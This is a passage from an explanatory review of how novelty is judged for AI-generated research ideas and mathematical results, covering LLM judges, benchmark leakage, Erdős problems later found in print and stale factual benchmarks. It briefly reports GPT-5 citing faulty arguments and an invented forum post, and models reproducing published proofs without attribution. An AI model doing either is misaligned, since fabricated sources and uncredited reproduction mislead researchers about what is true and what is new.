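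Developers often use such judges to decide which of two idea-generating systems is better. Sternlicht and colleagues simulated this comparison by pairing ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing the judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. An evaluator who tidies up the prompt between two rounds of testing could accidentally cause a shift that large.

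### What a literature search adds

In the experiments above, the judges had no earlier papers to read and relied on what they had learned in training. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried giving them related work. A model listed up to three contributions of each idea and wrote five search queries to probe them. The judge then received the abstract of the most relevant paper for each query.

The search excluded everything published after 1 March 2025, more than six months before the conference's abstract deadline of 19 September. Authors often post a preprint before they submit, and finding the tested paper's own preprint would make its idea look old. The gap keeps most of these preprints out, and a further check discards the paper itself if it still turns up. But the search also misses competing papers from the spring and summer of 2025, which the human reviewers could have known, so the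 labels and the search have different reference dates.

On pairs with a generated idea, counting ties as half right, the abstracts raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 10.7 points each. They made no significant difference to the other four judges' accuracy.

To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which the added papers turned a correct verdict in the single format into a wrong one. In one case, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel. After receiving one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, the judge had correctly described a weak idea as a broad composition of known parts, but called it novel after receiving five abstracts that did not contain the idea. The judge treated a gap in a small sample as a gap in the literature, which matters for anyone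 who judges novelty against a fixed pool. These ten cases cannot show how common either mistake is, since they were all chosen because the search did harm.

Five abstracts is a small sample, so a better search might have helped more. Sternlicht and colleagues built a judge on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the other six, and gave it the highest reasoning effort and unlimited searches of the preprint server arXiv. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the set with generated ideas. Claude Opus 4.6, with its five abstracts, scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as the searching judge.

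The date limit on this searching judge was only a prompt instruction to add a date filter to its queries and ignore any later papers it found. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been trained on the conference papers, or even their reviews, which have been public since November 2025. Either leak might have helped it, which makes its ordinary result more informative.

The cheapest plain prompt beat two specialised tools by 8 to 29 points of macro-F1, at as little as one thirty-second of the cost. One tool, the Idea Novelty Checker, collects papers through several kinds of search, filters and ranks them, and judges the idea against the top ten. The other, the AI Scientist judge, runs up to ten rounds of searching. The accuracy comparisons depend on the labels, and the labels for the generated ideas are the weakest part of the study.

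### The labels for generated ideas

Nobody reviewed most of the generated ideas, and Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each one was less novel than every paper in the novel set. They made this assumption plausible by using a model that was no longer among the strongest and giving it one attempt, without feedback or access to literature.

They also asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs without knowing which idea was human. Claude Opus 4.6, the best judge, had got 25 of these pairs wrong, so they were the most likely to contain a mislabelled idea. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

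That is good support for the ordering, but it comes from one person who spent about ten minutes on each pair, across many areas of AI. A specialist might have recognised more earlier work, or found merit in an idea that a generalist dismissed. The paired format requires only that the generated idea be less novel than an outstanding paper, while the single format requires the stronger assumption that it falls below the bar for a leading conference. As models improve, both assumptions will become harder to defend for newly generated ideas.

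### Two judges on the same day

Evaluators can measure agreement between judges without labels. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six language models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then judged the novelty of all 415 proposals. Both used the same tool to search arXiv for papers posted up to the same date, the day of the evaluation in October 2026.

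| Label | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct from existing work | 387 | 298 |
| Close variant of existing work | 28 | 115 |
| Equivalent to existing work | 0 | 2 |

If "distinct" means new, Claude Opus 5.5 rated 93% of the proposals as new and GPT-6.1 Sol rated 72% as new. A team that used Claude Opus 5.5 in the first round of an evaluation and GPT-6.1 Sol in the second would see novelty fall by 21 points even if the proposals and the literature stayed the same.

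Kanke reports the agreement between them as a kappa of 0.27. Cohen's kappa corrects for the fact that two judges who both say "distinct" most of the time will often agree by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own totals but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The totals in the table give

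$$p_e = \frac{387 \times 298 + 28 \times 115 + 0 \times 2}{415^2} \approx 0.69.$$

With that value, a kappa of 0.27 implies that $p_o$ is about 0.77. The two models gave the same label to roughly 320 of the 415 proposals, only about 35 more than expected by chance.

The totals also limit how high kappa could have been. Even if GPT-6.1 Sol had agreed with all 28 of Claude Opus 5.5's close variants, it would still have used that label for 87 other proposals, and kappa would have been about 0.31. The actual kappa of 0.27 is close to this limit and implies that GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on about 25 of the 28. The two judges therefore mostly ranked the proposals compatibly, but GPT-6.1 Sol applied the label more readily. This is less of a problem than the low kappa suggests, because an evaluator can correct for a difference in strictness more easily than for random disagreement.

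Part of the difference may come from the searches, since each model chose its own queries and may have found different papers. The experiment cannot show whether a judge found less or was more lenient about what it found. Both judges were also among the six models whose proposals they judged.

Kanke counts a proposal as new only if neither judge found close earlier work, so the stricter judge decides nearly every case. Even then, "new" means little more than "not yet published." The models also listed obvious follow-up experiments after reading only the original paper. About 44% of the proposals matched an experiment on these lists, and most of those proposals also counted as new. Somebody is likely to run the obvious experiments soon, so these verdicts could quickly become outdated.

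### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

Human judges may be inconsistent too. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked researchers at Duke University to fill in two surveys, typically a few weeks apart. Each survey contained six AI-generated ideas and one control idea taken from a published paper close to the participant's field. The control idea was the same both times, but participants didn't know it would return. They rated each idea on eight scales, including originality, and gave it an overall quality score from 0 to 10.

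The first version of the study reported a clear drift, with the control idea's overall score rising by 0.61 points between the surveys (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.04). That version used 7,182 ratings from 57 researchers, after excluding three whose answers were extremely inconsistent. A revised version excludes nobody and uses 7,938 ratings from 63 researchers. The rise is now 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried eight ways of treating outliers. The average rose by 0.31 to 0.48 points in all eight, but the rise was statistically significant in only one.

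There is stronger evidence that individual researchers score inconsistently than that the average score drifts. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had given the control idea the same score twice, was 0.59. With that much noise, one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before an evaluator could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. A panel's average is much steadier, so repeated ratings are more useful for groups than for individuals.

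The study measured quality more than novelty. Ratings of originality did not shift significantly between the two surveys, and their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.60 (weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones). The drift therefore does not show that experts come to see ideas as less novel within a few weeks.

New literature is an unlikely cause of the rise. The median gap in the first version was 24 days, little time for a field to change, and new publications should make an old idea look less original, not better. Participants who waited longer did not show significantly more drift either. Zhang and colleagues mention reading as a possible influence, but had no record of what participants read between surveys.

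Exposure to AI ideas is harder to rule out because everyone rated six of them in each survey, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. A run of poor AI ideas might make a human idea look better by contrast. The control idea did score lower when better ideas came before it, which slightly supports this explanation, but the effect was not significant.

Practice with the survey could also explain the drift in the main study. In a separate test, 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, and the scores they gave rose by only 0.13 points. The interval runs from −0.24 to 0.51, so the test doesn't rule out a practice effect as large as that drift.

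Even an uncertain drift can undermine a claim of progress. Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the score of the unchanged control idea rose by 0.44, so the increase may not mean the ideas were better.

### Later knowledge in a judge's memory

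A judge who applies an early reference date may know about later work, and benchmarks handle this differently. *PRISM* includes only literature published by the end of the submission year, so that each peer review is held to "the literature its author could have known". This excludes later corrections and critiques of earlier work.

One of the five automated reviewers in that benchmark, DeepReview, runs its own literature search, which covers only work available before the manuscript's submission date. The literature it searches can therefore end months before the literature used to check it. The other four don't search. They rely on the manuscript and on what they learned in training, which no search filter restricts.

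A date filter works on a search because each document comes with a date, and the software can leave out the late ones. Training turns text into adjustments to billions of numerical parameters, and a paper from 2025 changes many of the same parameters as a paper from 2015. There is no dated entry to remove. If $J_t$ stands for a judge whose training cutoff is $t$, the verdict is

$$v = J_t(x, C_{r,a}),$$

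and a filter on the search controls only $r$. When $t$ is later than $r$, the verdict can reflect anything published between the two dates. An evaluator can tell the model to ignore later work, but has no reliable way to check that it did.

This knowledge could distort the verdict in either direction. If hundreds of later papers adopted an idea, its familiarity may lead the model to rate it as less novel than it was. Information that the paper won an award may instead raise the rating. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the leak by adding a fixed amount to every score.

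The remedy is to ensure that $t$ comes before $r$. Sternlicht and colleagues chose six main judges with training cutoffs before the conference's submission deadline. A judge might still have seen a preprint of a paper, but not the reviewers' opinion of it. *PRISM* uses manuscripts from the latest conferences for the same reason, although not every developer publishes its model's cutoff. Kanke avoids the problem altogether by setting the reference date to the day of the evaluation. No model can have trained on papers from after that day, and the search covers the months between the end of the model's training and the evaluation.

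Choosing an early cutoff leaves a smaller mismatch. The search in the Sternlicht study stops in March 2025, and a model trained on text up to that summer could have learned from papers that the filter excluded. Without a search, such a judge can compare ideas only with work in its training data, so its training cutoff is in effect its reference date. Six judges with different cutoffs would then apply different reference dates to the same ideas.

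The protection also weakens over time, because new models will train on papers and reviews that are public now. RINoBench, presented in *Is this Idea Novel?*, already faces this problem. It contains 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, with novelty scores from 1 to 5 based on the reviewers' ratings. The judge also receives the titles and abstracts of works that the paper cited, about 25 on average, so the pool contains almost nothing from after the submission. But the seven models tested came out in 2024 and 2025, when the papers, their reviews and much of the work that followed were already online.

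If the models remembered the reviews, it helped them little. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, at 17.2 out of 100, and no model correctly identified any idea in the lowest category. The models' average errors ranged from 0.93 to 1.04 points, worse than the 0.86 that answering 3 every time would have given, based on the number of test ideas at each level. There is also no obvious sign that later publications made the ideas look old. We would expect many low scores if they had, but the models mostly answered 3 or 4. The results still can't exclude a leak, because a general tendency to give middling scores could hide one.

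RINoBench also drops an idea unless the reviewers' reasons all trace back to the idea itself or to the related works supplied with it. This makes the task fairer to a model that sees only those works, but it also removes many of the cases in which an expert knew of earlier work that the authors had missed, where a novelty check is most useful.

The labels remain a valid record of what reviewers thought in 2022 and 2023, but they are less suitable for comparing judges from different years. A newer model may be better at assessing novelty and may also know more about what happened after the reviews, and a single accuracy score cannot separate these two effects.

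## Mathematical results first counted as new and later found in print

Reviewers' opinions of novelty are hard to check because there is no answer key. They are easier to check in mathematics, because if an earlier paper seems to prove the same theorem, a mathematician can compare the two proofs. Since late 2025, mathematicians have found that several AI results first judged new had already appeared in old papers, in a website comment and, in one case, in a competition for school students.

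### What "open" means in a database of open problems

Most of these cases come from a single website. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, scattered across his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 because he struggled to keep track of which were still open. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, his public site listed 565 solved and 652 open problems by August 2026.

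"Open" in this database means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies, similarly defines it to mean that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Because such searches can miss published solutions, a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", and some of them had been solved years earlier.

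This distinction became news in October 2025. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check the literature, and it gave him a reference containing a solution to a listed problem. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to locate published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

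Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Readers took this to mean that GPT-5 had produced the proofs. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Bloom objected right away that the model had only found existing research he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

The searches were still useful because some of the solutions were very hard to find. Problem 1043, a question about regions defined by polynomials, comes from a 1958 paper that lists it with 15 others. Christian Pommerenke answered it in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems, and the published review of his paper did not mention the answer. Most of the work was in an earlier paper he wrote in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

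After this episode, Bloom and others began posting failed searches to the website as well. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. A certificate strengthens a novelty claim, but its reliability depends on the model and queries used, so it should list both and include a date.

### Seven hundred open problems

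The most detailed record of changing novelty verdicts comes from Google DeepMind. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia's built-in proof checker passed 212 answers.

Human mathematicians could not settle 12 of these answers, in some cases because the question was too open-ended. They judged 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50 relied on a reading he had not intended, and many of those readings made the question trivial.

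The longest and hardest step was checking whether those answers really addressed the problem and whether anyone had already published them. At one stage the team believed that nine solutions were new. The count had fallen to five when they posted the first version of the paper on 29 January 2026, and to four a week later.

| Outcome | Version of 29 January | Version of 5 February |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia solved all or part of it, no earlier solution known | 652, 654, 935, 1040, 1051 | 652, 654, 1040, 1051 |
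| Aletheia solved it, earlier solution found afterwards | 397, 659, 1089 | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia pointed to an existing solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Feng and colleagues attribute all of these reductions to earlier work and none to mathematical errors. The number of new results fell by more than half, so anyone who quotes such a count needs to give its date. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers material up to 20 October 2026, still reports five new solutions and eight old ones.

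Problem 935 was reclassified because Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to the website, read the paper and recognised the argument. He had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, about two weeks before Aletheia's run, in a comment on problem 367, which asks almost the same question. Whether the comment counts as earlier work depends on the reference pool. It would qualify under the European patent rule because it was public, but an evaluator who admits only papers would have left the count at five.

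### Where the earlier solutions were

Problem 397 is about the central binomial coefficients $\binom{2m}{m}$, which are the middle numbers in the even rows of Pascal's triangle: 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of some of these numbers to equal a product of different ones. Aletheia answered no by giving an infinite family. For every whole number $k \ge 3$, with $M = 8k^2 - 8k + 2$,

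$$\binom{2k}{k}\binom{4k-4}{2k-2}\binom{2M}{M} = \binom{2k-2}{k-1}\binom{4k}{2k}\binom{2M-2}{M-1}.$$

When $k = 3$, $M$ is 50 and the identity becomes

$$20 \times 70 \times \binom{100}{50} = 6 \times 924 \times \binom{98}{49}.$$

This is easy to check. The left side is $1{,}400\binom{100}{50}$, the right side is $5{,}544\binom{98}{49}$, and $\binom{100}{50}$ is 3.96 times $\binom{98}{49}$.

Other people later found the same family with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, an AI tool for formal proofs. The problem then turned out to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 test that helped select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone on a web forum had called the test problem "too easy", but a search of research journals would not have found it.

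Problem 1089 asks how many points in $d$-dimensional space are enough to guarantee at least $n$ different distances between them. Erdős wanted to know whether the smallest such number, $g_d(n)$, divided by $d^{\,n-1}$, approaches a limit as $d$ grows. For $n \ge 2$ it does, and the limit is $1/(n-1)!$. Bannai and Bannai had published enough to settle this in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked, so a search for papers that discuss his question would probably miss theirs.

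A result that solves a problem can even be published before the problem is posed. Erdős Problem 333 follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős and a co-author published in 1977, before he posed it. On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, announced a solution to Problem 333 that he believed was the first to any Erdős problem produced entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto asked other contributors to search the literature more carefully and said that he had now made this mistake twice.

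This has also happened with questions that Erdős didn't pose. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, dropped a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of group theory problems, because the answer was already in the literature.

### An upper bound on novelty

Feng and colleagues call their own classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". In the notation introduced earlier, the reference date $r$ stays at December 2025 while the assessment date $a$ moves forward. For a fixed set $S$ of correct solutions, the number that the judge $J$ considers new is

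$$N(a) = |\{\,x \in S : J(x, C_{r,a}) = \text{new}\,\}|.$$

The pool $C_{r,a}$ grows as people find more of the earlier work, so $N(a)$ can only fall or stay the same. The true number of new results is the value $N(a)$ would reach if the assessors found all the earlier work.

This holds only if the judge keeps the same standard for what counts as a match, and some cases are close. For problem 659, the team found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post, but the post omitted a case that a full solution must rule out. They counted the problem as already solved, though a stricter judge might not have. Problem 281 already had a published solution, but a language model found a different proof, which Feng and colleagues keep in their list of new AI solutions. If a later assessor counted only new answers, the total would drop by one even if no one had found any more earlier work.

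They also think that people may have found all the remaining solutions before, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, and never published them because the results seemed unimportant. They judge that none of the four would make a research paper on its own. This would explain why redundancy is so common here and, in their experience, rare in human research. Mathematicians often don't write up their solutions to easy problems, or mention them only in passing, which makes these results the hardest to find later.

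### Reproduction from training data

A system that reaches a result already in print may have worked it out or remembered it from training. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for a model reproducing something from its training data without citing the source. They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had opened the earlier solutions to the four problems it re-solved, but the logs can't show what the model absorbed in training.

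The four cases differ in how likely it is that the system found the result independently. Problem 935 looks like a real rediscovery, because the earlier source, van Doorn's comment on problem 367, appeared after the underlying model's training cutoff and the agent never visited the page. For problem 1089, Aletheia's reasoning repeatedly mentions the 1983 sequel to the Bannais' paper, and Feng and colleagues consider unattributed reproduction very likely. A novelty judge should reject both results, but only the solution to problem 935 is good evidence of the system's ability.

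*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a case in which two experienced researchers, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, were misled. They asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code built from graphs with $n$ vertices, seeking the minimum number of parity checks (the equations that define the code) needed to exclude certain patterns. A simple random construction shows that about $n$ are enough. GPT-5 first answered that this was the best possible, citing faulty arguments and an invented forum post. When challenged, it gave a correct and elegant proof that at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ are necessary.

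After GPT-5 proved a lower bound, Guruswami and Gopalan found a construction that matches it, which completed their answer to a question they had wondered about for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was exactly the same as his.

In a new conversation, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper when asked about the question. This suggests that researchers could quickly check whether a result is known by asking in a fresh session before announcing it. But Guruswami and Gopalan tried this only after they knew about the paper, and one success doesn't show how often the method works.

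### What a formal proof check settles

Many AI proofs now come with a version in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The software doesn't compare the theorem with earlier papers, so checking the proof of problem 397 would give the same result before and after somebody recognised the olympiad problem.

A library of formal proofs can't replace a literature search either, because it contains only a tiny share of published mathematics. Jiang and colleagues make this point about PriorProof, a test that looks for a proof's techniques in a dated collection of formal proofs. A technique missing from the collection may still be common in ordinary papers.

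The check also does not show that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as stated in the database, a nontrivial problem. Outside experts then found that Erdős had intended a different statement. The website had copied the statement accurately from his paper, which contained the flaw.

Barreto and Liam Price solved Problem 728, a question about divisibility, with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. Aristotle confirmed that the proof was logically sound, and nobody has to repeat that check. On novelty, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote only that to the best of his and others' knowledge the result was not in the literature, although they had found similar results with similar proofs. A forgotten paper could still overturn that assessment.

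### Tao's public record

Tao also started a public wiki that sorts AI contributions to Erdős problems by the type of help the AI gave and by what was already in the literature. It is no longer updated, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. Jiang and colleagues, including Tao, counted its entries in September.

| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI with little human involvement, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
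| AI with little human involvement, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI with little human involvement, building on earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
| Significant collaboration between people and AI | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Formalization of a proof or result | 184 |
| Rewriting | 9 |
| Computation | 3 |

The first two rows are the most useful for judging how long a verdict of "new" lasts. Together they have 81 entries for which nobody knew of comparable work at the start. Somebody later found such work for 24 of them, or about 30%. In the DeepMind study, this happened with four of the eight problems that Aletheia solved itself.

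Neither figure is a reliable error rate. A problem can appear in more than one row of Tao's record, "comparable" doesn't always mean identical, and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified solutions. The 30% could also be too low, because people had less time to look for precedents for the June solutions than for the January ones. An evaluator could allow for this with a survival curve, which tracks how many labels still hold as time passes.

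Larger surveys of AI in mathematics have done less checking. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI. These papers addressed 717 named open problems, of which a language model labelled 510 as fully resolved. The model relied on the authors' own descriptions and did not check the proofs. The 510 are therefore claimed solutions, and some of the results may overlap with earlier work.

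### Problems that many people had studied

So far, the results later found in print mostly concern obscure questions. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved were still listed as open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The risk of missing a published solution should be much smaller for a famous problem, because specialists know its history and would notice one.

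Problem 90, the unit distance problem, is the clearest example. The problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$, and most mathematicians believed him. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper about the proof, and Tim Gowers said that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The conjecture was so well known that an earlier published counterexample would very likely have been noticed before long.

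Problem 1196, which is less famous, concerns the possible size of sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Physics World, mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's formulation in terms of probability. The language model that Price used took a different approach and produced a proof of less than a page. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, writes that AI systems still mostly reuse known techniques, but that mathematicians saw signs of original thinking in this case.

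Bloom had criticised the use of his database as a benchmark, partly because so many of the problems AI solved were obscure. He later selected harder and more interesting problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Choosing such problems lowers the risk of missing a published solution, but someone still has to search the literature.

A much larger test of novelty began in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) reports that within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Neither Liu's summary of the release nor the discussion by Jiang and colleagues mentions a manuscript that matched earlier work.

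That is weak evidence that all the results are new. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, so the first readers had reason to check for errors before looking for earlier published results. The survey's evidence ends only two weeks after the release. Some of the claims concern famous questions, where someone would probably have found an earlier result quickly. For less familiar problems, the DeepMind study suggests that matches may take longer to find and that outside readers will find some of them.

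### Results that nobody has published

Even a perfect literature search can't find unpublished work. In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems from its then unreleased model Astra, and researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

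The most difficult case comes from biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had discovered a previously unknown set of enzymes, encoded in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The set's layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing method. Anthropic wrote that its scientists had given only high-level direction.

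Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. A Copenhagen biologist said that his team had studied the enzymes for four years, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

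Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

There is a good case for leaving the Copenhagen work out of the reference pool. An assessor can't search private files, and if undisclosed work could overturn a verdict, anyone could dispute a result by claiming to have had it first. Patent law mostly excludes undisclosed work too. Its exception for earlier unpublished applications works because the patent office holds a dated copy. A benchmark could make the same exception for private work with an independent timestamp, such as a manuscript already under review at a journal.

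Private work still matters for judging what the system achieved, even when it is left out of the pool. The enzyme system may have been new to the published record in September even if the Copenhagen team found it first. But if Claude, or the people directing it, already knew about the team's work, the result would be much weaker evidence that Claude can make discoveries. Finding out whether they knew would take records of what the model was trained on, what it retrieved during the search and what instructions the scientists gave it, because a better literature search can't settle that question.

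Unpublished results can also be useful for testing a model. In a case study in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, an immunologist asked GPT-5 Pro to predict how an experimental treatment would affect immune cells engineered to attack lymphoma. The model correctly predicted that the treated cells would kill more cancer cells, which the immunologist could check against an unpublished experiment from the lab. GPT-5 Pro also proposed a follow-up experiment and correctly predicted its result, but the lab had described that experiment in a preprint, so the model may have had access to the answer.

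## Audits of factual benchmarks whose answers have changed

The right answer to a factual question can change, whereas finding an old proof of an Erdős problem changes only the theorem's known history. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, asks for the world's most populous country and stores China as the correct answer. By 2025 the answer was India, so a model that answered India lost a mark.

*When Benchmarks Age* uses this example to introduce an audit of five widely used question sets. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, Natural Questions contains searches people typed into Google, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions with a supporting passage. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and SelfAware tests whether they recognise unanswerable questions. The audit team at the University of California, San Diego ran eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on the questions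 whose answers can change.

### Three stages and three measures

The team used a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to find the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that could change. The model classified each question three times, and the team took the majority vote. This flagged about 1,900 of the 25,705 questions, or 7.5%. Three researchers labelled 150 questions by hand, and the model had missed none of the time-sensitive ones. But its reported F1 score of 0.909 implies that about one in six of the questions it flagged in that sample were not time-sensitive.

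The next stage looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. The software tried Wikipedia first, using GPT-4o-mini to extract answers from the text, but this worked for only 22.3% of the questions. For the rest, it split each question into smaller ones and searched Google until Qwen2.5-14B rated the evidence as sufficient, with a limit of 15 searches.

In the last stage, a language model compared the stored answer, the retrieved answer and the tested model's answer in pairs to check whether each pair stated the same fact.

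Three measures summarise the comparisons. For question $i$ of the $n$ time-sensitive questions in a set, let $y_i$ be the stored answer, $y_i^*$ the current answer and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The *Dataset Drift Score* is the share of stored answers that differ from the current ones:

$$\text{DDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

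The *Evaluation Misleading Rate* is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and loses the mark because the stored answer is different:

$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

The *Temporal Alignment Gap* is the model's accuracy against the current answers minus its accuracy against the stored ones:

$$\text{TAG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\right)$$

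A positive gap means that the stored answers understate what the model knows about the present.

### How stale answers can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. The answers to 900 never change, and 40 of the other 100 answers are out of date. Evaluators test an older and a newer model on it.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 stable questions | 700 | 710 |
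| Correct on the 60 time-sensitive questions with valid answers | 42 | 43 |
| Old answer given to the 40 stale questions | 30 | 5 |
| Current answer given to the 40 stale questions | 2 | 28 |
| **Total against stored answers** | **772** | **758** |
| **Total against current answers** | **744** | **781** |

The older model scores 14 marks higher than the newer one when graded against the stored answers, but 37 marks lower when graded against the current ones. The drift score is 40%. The misleading rate is 28% for the newer model and 2% for the older one, and the gap is +23 points for the newer model and −28 points for the older one.

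The lead moved by 51 marks although only 40 answers were stale. One stale answer can shift the lead by two marks, because the newer model can lose a mark for a correct answer while the older model gains one for an outdated answer. If a share $f$ of a benchmark's answers is stale, the difference between two models' scores can be off by as much as $2f$.

In the San Diego results, Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen2.5-14B on BoolQ's time-sensitive questions by 70.0% to 59.1% against the stored answers, but lost by 57.6% to 63.8% against the retrieved ones. However, Qwen2.5-14B also helped to retrieve the current answers. If a model misreads a fact the same way when retrieving answers and when being tested, it will look up to date when it is wrong. GPT-4o-mini was also used for both, and these two models had some of the highest misleading rates.

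### Results for the five question sets

The table gives the published results. All figures except the number of questions are percentages or percentage points, and the last three columns cover only the time-sensitive questions.

| Question set | Questions | Time-sensitive share | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model | Alignment gap, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
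| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 2.2 | 37.1 | 9.2 to 19.9 | −3.6 to +8.4 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 13.8 | 63.8 | 7.6 to 17.1 | −12.4 to +4.9 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 9.5 to 24.1 | −4.0 to +13.0 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 19.6 | 36.9 | 8.1 to 23.1 | −7.5 to +15.6 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 11.2 | 28.3 | 10.5 to 22.5 | +1.4 to +15.9 |

The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions, the highest and lowest of the five, don't fit the other results. GPT-4o-mini matched 77.8% of BoolQ's current answers and 73.3% of its stored ones. When a question's current and stored answers differ, the model's answer can match only one of them, so the two percentages can add up to at most 200 minus the drift score. They add up to 151.1, so the drift score cannot exceed 48.9%.

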